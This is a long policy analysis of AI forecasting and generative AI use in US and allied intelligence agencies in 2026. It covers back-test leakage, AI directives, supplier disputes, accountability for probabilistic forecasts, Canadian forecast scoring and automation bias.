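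The researchers scored the answers by subtracting the average absolute error from 1, so a forecaster who always answered 50 percent would score 0.50. The models averaged 0.72. They did best on economic questions (0.79), such as whether gas prices would rise after Qatar stopped production. They did worse on whether the war would draw in other countries and on how Iran's new leadership would behave (both 0.67). Intelligence analysts would recognize some of the errors. Gemini 3.1 Flash gave a high probability that Britain would join the war directly, apparently because opposition politicians were loudly demanding it, while other models gave more weight to the absence of British warships from the Gulf.

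Li and colleagues say their study is not a benchmark. It would make a poor one because it has no human forecasters or base rates for comparison, and scoring by absolute error rewards overconfidence. Many questions were also vague, such as whether the conflict "could" lead to something, and the researchers counted events as not having happened if they had not occurred by the time of writing. The pattern across subjects is plausible, but with so few questions it only suggests where an agency should test more carefully.

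### When the answer leaks into the test

One of the quoted answers, given for 28 February, mentions "the appointment of Mojtaba Khamenei" as Iran's supreme leader, an event the study's own timeline puts on 3 March. Later news may therefore have reached the model despite the researchers' precautions.

Such leakage is the main danger in back-tests, in which a model "forecasts" events that have already happened. Back-tests are attractive because they give results immediately, while a live test of a two-year forecast takes two years. But the outcome can reach the model through its training data, a search engine or the wording of the question. Li and colleagues cite research showing that telling a model to pretend it doesn't know the outcome does not help much. Searches are difficult to control because websites update old articles. A system meant to forecast as of July 2024 might search for an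 analysis of Google's share price and find a page that gives the price in December.

Alur and colleagues used another model to check their system's search results for leaks and estimated that about 1.65 percent contained one. Removing every forecast that the checker flagged barely changed the Brier score, from 0.1159 to 0.1161. This is reassuring but incomplete, because the checker missed 9 of the 25 leaks that people found in a sample of 502 results, and removing flagged forecasts does not address those. Their live test is cleaner evidence because leakage was impossible. The system's Brier score of 0.100 was slightly better than the market's 0.111, though 64 questions are too few to show a real difference. Chandak and colleagues were stricter and let their model read only from a fixed archive of news that ended a month before each question's outcome.

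An intelligence agency would have one advantage in testing a model on past events, because a cable from February 2014, for example, has a reliable date and has not been altered since. But any model the agency could use in 2026 was trained on text reporting that Russia seized Crimea the following month. Models are most likely to have memorized the outcomes of famous surprises, which are the cases an agency would most like to use to test a warning system. That leaves events too recent to be in the model's training data, and open questions whose answers the agency will have to wait for.

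## Generative AI inside the agencies, 2023–2026

AI forecasters matched professionals on public questions in 2026, but there is almost no public evidence that intelligence agencies use them. The agencies have been more open about using generative AI to summarise and draft text, and the CIA plans to have it check drafts against analytic standards.

### Summaries and the first AI-generated report

Agencies first turned to AI because they collect more material than people can read. Ewbank (2024), who had led the CIA's digital directorate, wrote that the agency used AI to sort, translate and transcribe material for its analysts. According to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, the CIA's OSIRIS platform uses language models to summarise large volumes of public information, and analysts can ask its chatbot questions.

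On 9 April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the year before and had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) gives the fullest account of the speech. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that no human took part in writing the report.

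The news coverage does not identify the report's subject or readers, so it is not clear what kind of report this was. Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), a technologist's account of the speech, calls it a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the branch that recruits and runs spies. If that is right, it may have been raw reporting, such as a write-up of what an informant said. Software that puts meeting notes into a standard format has to be accurate, but it doesn't have to predict whether a government will fall.

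The report was a first for the CIA but may not have been a first for the United States. In a passage on analyzing satellite and drone imagery, the Cipher Brief piece says that some AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement.

Ellis expects all the CIA's analytic platforms to have AI "coworkers" within two years to draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts with tradecraft standards and point out trends for people to examine. He said officers will manage teams of AI agents within a decade. He also said people would stay involved and that the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts".

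### Drafting, checking and forecasting

That last promise is hard to keep if the software drafts key judgments. Suppose it processes a week of reports about a border dispute and produces the sentence that one side "is likely to reinforce its positions this month". If the analyst leaves "likely" in, the finished report contains a probability generated by a language model, even though nobody asked for a forecast.

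A probability written by a drafting tool could easily be worse than an AI forecaster's, because the tool does not average several runs or recalibrate the result unless someone builds those steps in. An analyst who wants to make her own judgment could decide on a percentage before she opens the draft.

Checking a draft against standards is a safer job for software. A program can detect whether a forecast contains one of ICD 203's terms, or whether a confidence level appears in the same sentence. Such a check would be useful if, as one former analyst claims, very few assessments use the official scale. But it can't determine whether "likely" should have been "unlikely", because that depends on the events being forecast, so a report could pass every automated check and still be badly wrong.

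The same software could save each probability with its date and the question it answers, which would be more valuable. ICD 203 does not require such a record, but a tool that already reads every draft could build one with almost no extra work for the analyst. Ellis's reported remarks do not include this idea.

They do not mention AI-generated probabilities either. The Cipher Brief piece lists "machine-assisted forecasting" among the things agencies will need to offer policymakers, which suggests its author did not regard it as routine. This is only weak evidence that agencies aren't doing it, because they keep many methods secret. The Pentagon's ICEWS conflict models, for example, led to a classified version years ago. An analyst with a chatbot on a classified network can also ask it for a percentage without any official programme, and the report may not show it. Outsiders therefore cannot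 tell whether, or how often, a language model's probability has influenced finished intelligence.

Ellis said that analysts were experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite AI output, according to The Cipher Brief. The piece takes this to raise the question, among others, of what level of confidence should accompany a machine's findings. Even a plain summary can raise this question. If a model summarizes 200 intercepted messages and omits the two that contradict the rest, an analyst who relies on the summary will be too confident, and the summary will not show the omission. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an article in a CIA journal, argued that generative AI needs plenty of reliable data, but that the information available on intelligence questions is usually fragmentary and contradictory.

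### The CIA director's "smart risks"

On 30 June 2026 CIA director John Ratcliffe told an Amazon Web Services conference that the agency would "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go", and that "only people can decide which path to follow". According to his prepared text, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (CIA, 2026), an agency-wide technology purchase used to take up to 24 months, and the security assessment at least nine more. The CIA now aims to complete most acquisitions within six months, and it had made nearly 400 in the six months before the speech.

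Correcting course works well when mistakes show up quickly. If a translation tool garbles Farsi, a linguist will probably notice the same day. A forecasting tool's mistakes take much longer to find. By the usual statistical standards, an agency needs more than 100 resolved forecasts to distinguish a true rate of 80 percent from one of 70 percent, and many questions in finished intelligence take a year or more to resolve. Ratcliffe's policy is reasonable for translation and drafting, but it would work for probabilities only if someone scored the forecasts against outcomes. His speech mentioned neither forecasting nor measures of accuracy.

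### Other American agencies and allies

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, has automated speaker identification and translation in more than 90 languages, The Cipher Brief reports. Collins (2026), in *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*, writes that the NSA is also reorganising, and that its new structure will include an AI centre and should be fully working in January 2027. She also lists DIA among the agencies that plan to expand their use of AI. DIA once went furthest in giving readers percentages, but the public record of its work with AI is thin.

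Less is public about America's allies. Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, was using AI in 2024, according to Semafor. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that British agencies have said they can use Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model with restricted access, through the UK's AI Security Institute. Neither report says that the agencies use AI to estimate probabilities.

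Britain commissioned research on how to report uncertainty when AI has contributed to an assessment. The Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for AI research, published *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* in 2024 for the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for ministers. The study concluded that analysts would fall behind without AI, but that AI could add to the uncertainty in their work and make its limits harder to explain. It recommended that PHIA, which maintains the British scale, write guidance on the subject, and that reports stay readable for ministers without technical knowledge, with details of a system's performance available on request. This approach would suit machine-generated probabilities, since most ministers need only the number and the reasons, and a sceptical minister could ask for the system's past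 scores.

### Rules on AI in analysis

The main American policy on AI in national security changed on 5 June 2026, when President Donald Trump used the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to rescind President Joe Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 and "associated guidance". Biden's memorandum, from October 2024, had set limits on the use of AI and rules for managing its risks. Between the two memoranda, ODNI issued a standard on citing sources and a directive on AI, ICD 505.

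| Document | Date | What it means for analysts | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Memorandum 25 | October 2024 | Limits on uses of AI, risk management | Rescinded |
| Standard on citing open sources | December 2024 | How to cite AI services and AI-generated text | Apparently in force |
| ICD 505 | January 2025 | Analysts stay accountable and can reject AI findings | Probably in force, with outdated references |
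| NSPM-11 | June 2026 | Faster adoption, several suppliers | In force |

ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the closest thing the intelligence community has to public rules for AI forecasters. It covers them because it defines AI as a system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions". Staff remain accountable for analysis they derive from AI and must be able to challenge and reject its findings when appropriate. Agencies must tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless secrecy prevents it. Where relevant, AI tools must let analysts follow ICD 203. Agencies must also audit their AI, test it for unexpected changes in performance and enter each model in a shared registry.

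These rules are sensible, but they don't fully cover probabilities. The directive's policy section requires performance audits but sets no measure for forecasts, so an agency could argue that it had complied without ever calculating a Brier score. Readers notified that AI influenced a report also wouldn't know whether a model had chosen the word "likely".

Most of ICD 505 does not apply to free public tools that staff use unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. An analyst might, for example, type an unclassified question about an election into a free chatbot and get an answer of 70 percent. The citation standard may still require her to cite the chatbot, which would at least show readers where the 70 percent came from. That standard covers generative AI and applies to all-source analysis, as a trainer of open-source analysts told Federal News Network.

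Trump's memorandum probably did not cancel ICD 505. The directive takes its authority from the National Security Act and other laws, not from Biden's memorandum, and NSPM-11 directs agencies to update their policies. ODNI also includes ICD 505 in its list of directives. A lawyer could still call it "associated guidance", because it says that it advances the goals of Biden's memorandum. Parts of it no longer work as written, because they require agencies to assess the impact of their AI consistently with the rescinded memorandum and to build that memorandum's restrictions into their risk framework. The provisions on accountability and on challenging AI's findings do not depend on Biden's text.

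A replacement for ICD 505 may be coming, but ODNI does not appear to have published one. In March 2026 ODNI was drafting a policy framework and standards to speed up the adoption of AI, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (2026). NSPM-11 ordered a governance policy for AI in national security systems within 90 days (by 3 September) and methods for testing AI within 120 days (by 3 October).

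NSPM-11 contains nothing on analytic standards. Its accountability section makes commanders and agency heads responsible for preventing censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance. The privacy group EPIC calls even this "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The memorandum's general demand that AI be reliable is more relevant to forecasting, but the memorandum defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure". That definition fits a translation service better than a forecaster, because events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 70 percent chance still don't happen 30 percent of the time.

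### Dependence on suppliers

Agencies buy or license the leading language models from a few companies, and in February 2026 the US government had a dispute with one of them, Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", but the company refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out that included classified settings. Replacing the tools could take several months or longer, according to Nextgov's *Trump directs government to 'immediately cease' using Anthropic technology* (2026). The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

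Axios reported in April that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos despite the Pentagon's ban on the company that makes it. Such a ban is evidently hard to enforce when an agency badly wants the company's model.

Two courts then ruled differently on designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation, made under a different rule. That ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). The majority accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might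 alter Claude to stop it performing some national security tasks. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

Ellis said in April that the CIA could not let "the whims of a single company" limit its use of AI, and that it wanted several suppliers. NSPM-11 made this a policy for all the agencies. They must buy advanced models from multiple vendors and ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable a system or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year.

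This policy helps with forecasting because an agency that licenses several companies' models can average their forecasts, provided it leaves out the weak ones. The rule against unannounced changes also helps. If a supplier updates its model in May without telling the agency, the agency can no longer assume that the scores from January to April describe the system it is using.

Replacing a model has the same effect as a quiet update. Suppose an agency has spent a year collecting 150 resolved forecasts from one company's model, and then a political dispute forces it to switch. The new model may well be better, but it has no record on the agency's own questions. Rerunning the old questions won't fully solve the problem because of the risk of leakage. A better approach is to run both models side by side for several months on questions that are still open. An agency can plan for that when it upgrades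 voluntarily, but it may not get the chance if it has to stop using a supplier immediately.

Buying several models also does little to reduce an agency's dependence on cloud providers. SC Media reports that Amazon has announced a $1 billion incentive programme for the intelligence community. If an agency runs models from three companies on one provider's cloud, a dispute with that provider could cut off all three.

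### Support that the crowd platforms never had

Generative AI has a permanent owner and a regular place in analysts' work, which the US prediction market never had. ICD 505 requires every agency to name a chief AI officer with authority to speak for it on AI. The CIA's director and deputy director promote AI in speeches, and the president has ordered its adoption. In October 2026 the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, also took over the White House's AI portfolio (DiMolfetta 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). The agencies' AI budgets are secret, but nearly 400 technology purchases in six months suggest that money is less of an obstacle for AI than it was for the prediction market, which lost its funding in 2020.

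High-level support can disappear, as it did for DIA's percentages. Tulsi Gabbard was director of national intelligence in March, when ODNI was drafting its AI framework, and Clayton held the job by October. Generative AI is less vulnerable to such changes because the Biden and Trump administrations both wanted agencies to adopt it faster, and analysts will have everyday reasons to keep a tool that translates and edits for them.

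However, this support is for AI in general and would not automatically extend to an AI forecaster. Ellis and Ratcliffe praised AI mainly for speed and scale, but a forecast that disagrees with an analyst's draft would slow her down, at least if she took the disagreement seriously. A faster drafting tool also doesn't address the objection of officials who told Samotin and colleagues that numerical probabilities were of little use to them.

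A forecaster built into the AI coworkers would still have one large advantage over the prediction market, which analysts had to seek out. The CIA could update the software to show a probability beside every draft judgment. Analysts would then see forecasts every day without asking for them, possibly before anyone had checked how accurate the system was on questions like theirs.

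## Who answers for a machine's probability

Vague wording protects the people who write it, as Kent complained, but a number becomes part of their record. Some of the officials Samotin and colleagues interviewed thought managers feared such a record, and Tetlock and Mellers (2011) argue in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* that this fear is rational, given how politicians treat the agencies.

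Critics blamed the agencies for failing to piece together the evidence before the September 11 attacks, and later for inferring too much from the evidence before the Iraq war. An agency that has just missed a threat warns more readily and gets a reputation for false alarms. It then becomes more reluctant to warn and misses the next threat. Tetlock and Mellers call this "accountability ping-pong" and explain it with signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise.

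Suppose an agency rates how alarming the evidence is in each case. Harmless cases average 0 and real threats average 1.5, both with a standard deviation of 1, so their ratings overlap. The agency issues a warning whenever the rating passes a threshold.

| Situation | Threshold | Threats it warns of, per 100 | False alarms per 100 harmless cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any scandal | 0.75 | 77 | 23 |
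| After a missed threat | 0 | 93 | 50 |
| After a false alarm | 1.5 | 50 | 7 |

The agency is equally good at telling threats from harmless cases in all three rows. Punishment has changed only the kind of mistake it makes. To make fewer mistakes of both kinds, it would have to improve its analysis, and it cannot find out which methods work unless it scores its forecasts.

An agency that reports a probability also doesn't have to choose the threshold for action, because officials can decide for themselves how to weigh false alarms against missed attacks. An official who finds even a 1 percent risk of an attack intolerable can act on that estimate without pressing analysts for a higher one. The drawback, according to Tetlock and Mellers, is that politicians would have to admit how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed attack, and few want to do that.

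They also warn that the first agency to publish its scores might lose credibility for its mistakes rather than gain it for honesty, and might compare poorly with a prediction market. The second worry was well founded, since the intelligence community's own prediction market later beat the forecasts in 41 intelligence reports.

### What one miss proves

When forecasts of 70 percent are sound, the predicted event still fails to happen three times in ten, so a single outcome can refute a forecast only if it was 0 or 100 percent.

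Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an analyst is overconfident, so that events the analyst rates at 70 percent happen only 60 percent of the time. A miss has a 40 percent chance if the overseer is right and a 30 percent chance if the analyst is well calibrated. One miss therefore raises the overseer's suspicion from 50 percent to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.3), or 57 percent, which is a poor reason to end the analyst's career.

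How many forecasts would he need? Over *n* separate forecasts, a calibrated analyst's success rate varies around 70 percent with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ *n*). By the usual rule of thumb, a gap of two standard errors is unlikely to be luck. For a gap of ten points,

2 × √(0.21 ÷ *n*) = 0.10
*n* = 4 × 0.21 ÷ 0.01 = 84

Even 84 forecasts are somewhat too few. An analyst whose true rate is 60 percent will score above 60 percent about half the time, and the overseer would then fail to catch her. He needs about 175 forecasts to catch her four times in five. The forecasts also have to concern separate events, because ten forecasts about the same war can all fail together.

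### Accountability for results and for method

People can be held accountable for whether their judgments proved right (outcome accountability) or for how they reached them (process accountability). In Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, David Mandel classed ICD 203 as a process rule, which is a fair description because most of its standards concern sources and argument. Process accountability seems more just, since analysts control their methods but not events. Agencies also prefer it. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010) reported in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* that many people in the intelligence community resisted measuring accuracy and wanted critical reviews instead.

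Those reviews are less dependable than they look. In *Better Together*, 15 people graded 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, using criteria based on ICD 203. Even after training, any single grader's scores were unreliable, and the researchers recommend panels of at least three. Reliable grades would still be of little use if highly graded reports were no more accurate than others. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) point out that agencies never systematically tested the techniques they recommended, some of which may make analysis worse.

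The best comparison of accountability for accuracy and accountability for process comes from the last year of IARPA's forecasting tournament. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, gave 1,850 volunteers the same training and up to 137 questions over ten months, and randomly assigned them to groups with different rules. One group was accountable only for accuracy and received a Brier score whenever a question closed. A second was accountable only for process. Half of its monthly score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as frequent updating, and half from other forecasters' ratings of its written explanations. For a third, accuracy and process counted equally.

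| Accountable for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readings of an explanation that changed the reader's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.139 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.149 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.165 | 10.6% |

The Brier scores are half the published ones, to match the scale used here. The accuracy group's lead grew over the season. Individual forecasters' scores differed by about 0.009 between the accuracy and process groups, much less than the group averages did.

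The process group wrote the more persuasive explanations, and its colleagues benefited. About 85 percent of the changes readers made were improvements, whichever group had written the explanation. The mixed rule reduced accuracy only slightly and kept most of the persuasiveness. It is probably the best model for an agency, which needs reasons as well as accurate numbers.

Chang and colleagues also ran a group with no accountability, which scored 0.206, but its members had no training or feedback, and the researchers concede that the groups were poorly matched. More importantly, none of these volunteers could lose a job over a bad forecast. Outcome accountability in the experiment meant a running score over as many as 137 questions. The results don't support punishing an analyst over one failure, which is what outcome accountability has often meant in Washington.

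### Scoring 1,514 Canadian forecasts

Alan Barnes's Middle East and Africa division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat has shown that an agency can score the accuracy of its forecasts on real work. The division writes for the Privy Council Office and other senior officials. Its analysts got used to writing odds beside their words, though the odds appeared only in internal drafts, not in finished reports. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, used those drafts to score work that 15 analysts did between March 2005 and December 2011.

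The reports contained 3,881 judgments. Of these, 2,315 were plain forecasts, and the rest were explanations or took the form "if X happens, Y is likely". Analysts had given numerical probabilities for 1,943 of the forecasts. Two experts from outside the division then determined what had happened, and they agreed on 90 percent of the 50 forecasts that both checked. About a fifth of the forecasts with numerical probabilities were too vague for a clear answer. After a few other exclusions, 1,514 remained.

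About 94 percent of these forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent, and the average Brier score was 0.074. A forecaster who gave every event the overall base rate would have scored 0.240. The exclusions did not explain the result. Putting the ambiguous cases back with partial credit raised the score only to 0.090, and treating the forecasts without numbers as 50 percent raised it to 0.097.

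The base rate is a weak benchmark here, however. An analyst could predict either that a president would be elected or that he would not, so the base rate partly reflects how analysts worded their forecasts. One published example gives odds of 1 in 10 that either of two countries would start a war within six months, and anyone who always predicted peace would do well on questions like that. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up with 2,013 codable forecasts, found no evidence that easy topics explained the good scores. Key judgments, which agencies put at the front of a report, did as well as the rest.

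The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, which was worse on difficult questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that people become cautious when they must defend their forecasts to sceptical managers and officials. If so, accountability had a drawback in this division too, because readers received weaker warnings and reassurances than the analysts' knowledge justified.

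Mandel and Barnes corrected this with a simple table that changed 75 percent to 90 and 90 percent to 100, for example. The average gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies fell from 12.7 points to 4.6. They tested the table on the same forecasts they had fitted it to, so the improvement is probably somewhat overstated. The table also changes 10 percent to zero, and an agency that exists to warn of unlikely disasters should not make that change.

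The score reflects the division's work more than any one person's. An analyst drafted each forecast, but a manager reviewed it and colleagues often contributed. The average analyst also had only about 100 scoreable forecasts in nearly seven years, spread over nine levels of probability, which is far too few to tell whether one person's "75 percent" was sound.

Few agencies have followed the Canadians in tracking the accuracy of their forecasts. Mandel and Irwin (2021) report in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations still do not. Mandel said in *Policy Options* that this was not too surprising, given how long it takes to look up what happened.

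### Retractions and dismissals in 2025 and 2026

Officials can also disown analysis, or dismiss the people responsible for it, for reasons unrelated to a forecasting record. On 20 February 2026 CIA director John Ratcliffe ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 intelligence products. According to the CIA (2026), the President's Intelligence Advisory Board had picked them out of hundreds from the past decade, and an internal review led by deputy director Michael Ellis agreed. The CIA said they fell short of tradecraft standards and were not independent of political considerations, but its announcement cited no forecast that had proved wrong. Ratcliffe released redacted versions of three of the products, which concerned women in violent white extremist movements, pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and shortages of contraceptives during the pandemic.

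Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the decision and said he had been sending such reports back for years because "they contain no intelligence" (CNN, *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards*, 2026). Mark Warner, the committee's Democratic vice chairman, objected in a statement that a politically appointed board appeared to be dictating what analysis was acceptable (*Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products*, 2026).

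Stabile (2026), in *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, defends the 2021 report on extremism by arguing that it has aged well. The report described women taking on new roles in propaganda and recruitment, and in 2025 a court sentenced Dallas Humber, who had done both for the Terrorgram network, to 30 years in prison. Her case fits the report's judgment but doesn't show how common such roles are. Even a perfect record would not answer the CIA's complaint, because an accurate report can still reflect a political choice of subject, which a Brier score doesn't measure.

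The dismissals of 2025 raised a similar problem. The National Intelligence Council had concluded that Venezuela's government did not direct the gang Tren de Aragua to enter the United States, which undercut the administration's case in court. According to Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, the council's acting chair refused to "rethink" the judgment, and the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, then removed him. Gabbard fired two senior officials over the assessment in May 2025. Curlee also says the administration fired the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency over battle damage assessments that contradicted the president.

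The administration says it is restoring objectivity and ending the "weaponization" of intelligence. Curlee is a committed critic who commissioned the Venezuela assessment herself while at the National Security Council. Her account is still worth taking seriously because she acknowledges that Ratcliffe's review of the earlier assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election found real problems, including a rushed timetable.

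The Venezuela and battle damage judgments were about hidden facts, so there was no set date by which events would show who was right. A good forecasting record might have helped the dismissed officials with a neutral overseer, but it could not have proved those particular judgments right. Numbers might even have put the officials at greater risk, because "10 percent" contradicts a president more plainly than "unlikely" does. Tetlock and Mellers considered the possibility that politicians see intelligence as a tool when in power and a target when out of it. Scoring forecasts would do little to help analysts under such leaders.

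### Would analysts blame the machine?

Agreeing with an AI forecaster could protect an analyst from blame in a way that her own record cannot. Chang and colleagues note that following standard practice is politically prudent, because a person who fails can still say she followed the guidelines. Once an agency has an official AI forecaster with a good record, agreeing with it becomes standard practice.

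Suppose the system gives a coup a 30 percent chance and the analyst believes the chance is 60 percent. By her own estimate, a report that predicts a coup will be wrong 40 percent of the time, and a report that follows the machine and predicts no coup will be wrong 60 percent of the time. But suppose she would get only half the blame for an error the machine had also made. Her expected blame is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 if she follows the machine and 0.40 if she overrules it, so she has a reason to follow it even though she thinks it is wrong. In this example, she has that reason whenever following the machine would reduce her blame for an error by more than a third.

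Nobody has published a test of whether following software protects analysts from blame inside an intelligence agency. Under ICD 505, staff remain accountable for analysis they derive from AI, but a directive cannot control how much sympathy colleagues feel for someone who went along with the software. Going along with it would probably protect analysts best on routine judgments that few people ever review. After a famous failure, a congressional committee would want to question the analyst and ask why she had ignored her own sources.

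The machine might also protect an analyst from political pressure, since she could point out that software, which has no career at stake, produced the same unwelcome estimate. This protection is weak because a director who dislikes a forecast can have the system run again until it gives a more agreeable one, or can replace the model on the grounds that it is biased. The White House's June 2026 memorandum on AI already makes agency heads responsible for preventing ideological bias.

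### Would every forecast be scored?

Software can automatically save each forecast and the material behind it. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues that AI tools will turn analysis into a "searchable, indexable, and auditable log", whereas a finished report leaves out most of the steps behind it. Software could also do much of the checking of outcomes, at least for public events. Sample size would be less of a problem because an AI forecaster could answer 84 separate questions in a morning, although the agency would still have to wait to learn the outcomes.

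An agency that logs a machine's estimates may never calculate the scores. The DIA printed percentages in the 1970s but did not consistently check them, although it had the material to do so. A log also gives agencies a new reason to fear investigation. If a perfectly calibrated system gives 10 percent to 1,000 events, about 100 of them will happen, and a hostile investigator could search the log for those 100 and present them as missed warnings. The agency's best defence would be the score for all 1,000, so keeping a log and scoring it is safer than only keeping it.

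The best reason to expect progress is that agencies may accept scores for software more easily than for staff, since a poor result embarrasses a supplier and not a colleague. But if the log also contains the analyst's estimate, managers can score her with the same program, and she may respond by leaving the box empty or copying the machine's figure. Although logging makes scoring easy, it will become routine only if someone senior requires it and promises that no one will lose a job over a single log entry.

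### Signatures and records

*AI and Expertise*, an essay in the CIA's own journal by a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as delegation. Decision-makers cannot attend a foreign cabinet meeting or inspect an enemy's missiles, so they hand over their "senses and sense-making" to an intelligence service. An analyst who uses an AI forecaster delegates part of that work again. The decision-makers did not choose the software and may not know about it, so the analyst or her agency has to answer to them for it.

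Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, divides work between analysts and machines by ability. She counts assessing confidence and bringing out dissent among an analyst's core tasks, and writes that "AI cannot think". Part of her evidence is that language models produce the same claim when prompted, which is weak evidence about what they can do. AI forecasters now roughly match professionals on public questions, so a division based on what machines cannot do may not last. Responsibility is a firmer basis, because an overseer can question an analyst under oath and an agency can discipline her, however good the software becomes.

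No one person can answer for every part of a machine's probability estimate. The analyst can reasonably answer for the wording of the question, any secret evidence the system did not have, and the figure in the report, but not for the system's calibration, which depends on hundreds of forecasts she never saw. The office that runs the system should sign for that. The official who makes the decision answers for it. Juliette Kayyem, a former Homeland Security official, told the June 2026 panel reported by Harvard Kennedy School that she wants prediction to take her "up to the point of decision", with a human responsible from there.

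These signatures mean little without a record. Curlee lists the markings that make an intelligence product accountable, including a date, a serial number, the office that wrote it and descriptions of the sources. She says that a CIA note on China, which the White House released in July 2026, had none of these markings. The record for a machine-generated probability needs a few entries beyond those she lists.

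| Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Exact question and deadline | Allows someone to score the forecast |
| Model version, date and material it read | Shows which system made the forecast, and from what |
| Every run, including unused ones | Exposes anyone who reran the system to get a better answer |
| Analyst's own estimate, entered first | Separates her record from the machine's |
| Final figure, and who changed it | Identifies who has to explain it |
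| Outcome, and who determined it | Completes the score |

Curlee would also have Congress require agencies to preserve dissents and to give the intelligence committees a written reason for any retraction. The same rule would suit deletions from a forecast log.

If an agency recorded both the machine's estimate and the analyst's, it could judge her by how much her changes improve accuracy. Suppose she raises the machine's estimate from 30 percent to 50. The Brier score improves from 0.49 to 0.25 if the event happens and worsens from 0.09 to 0.25 if it does not. One case proves almost nothing, but after a hundred or more her manager would have a fair idea of whether to encourage her to overrule the machine.

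## When people trust a forecast too much or too little

Intelligence agencies have had more trouble getting people to look at numerical forecasts than to question them. Very few finished reports cited the intelligence community's prediction market, although it was more accurate than the reports researchers compared it with. That record gives little reason to expect analysts to believe a machine too readily.

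A drafting tool can show an analyst a probability, with fluent reasons attached, before she has formed a view. The best AI forecasters are also accurate, which can itself lead people to rely on them too much. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review that found people made more errors of overreliance with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied.

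Psychologists call overreliance on a machine's advice automation bias. It can mean following wrong advice (an error of commission) or failing to act because the software raised no alarm (an error of omission). The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, means rejecting an algorithm's advice despite evidence that it is better than the alternative. It can be just as deadly. Before the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected its output, according to Kahn and colleagues.

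### Security professionals who discounted advice

*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) compared 70 American national security professionals with 301 people recruited online. Participants estimated a man's weight from a photograph and gave probabilities for three events, including whether Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union before July 2017. They all then received the same advice and could revise their answers. Some were told the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it came from people.

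The researchers measured the weight each person placed on the advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who starts at 60 percent, is advised 20 and moves to 50 has given the advice a weight of 0.25. The lay people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people. The professionals gave little weight to either, less than the 0.3 typical in such studies. The two groups were about equally accurate after human advice, but the professionals were less accurate than the lay people after algorithmic advice.

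The result for accuracy is weaker than the result for behaviour because it depends on only three forecasts. The advice gave a 20 percent chance that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, and Tesla narrowly missed that figure. It gave a 54 percent chance to Britain's move, which happened, and only a 12 percent chance to Western sanctions over a cyber attack, which came two days before the deadline. Its average Brier score was 0.34, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50 percent. On the sanctions question, a professional who ignored the advice may well have made a more accurate forecast.

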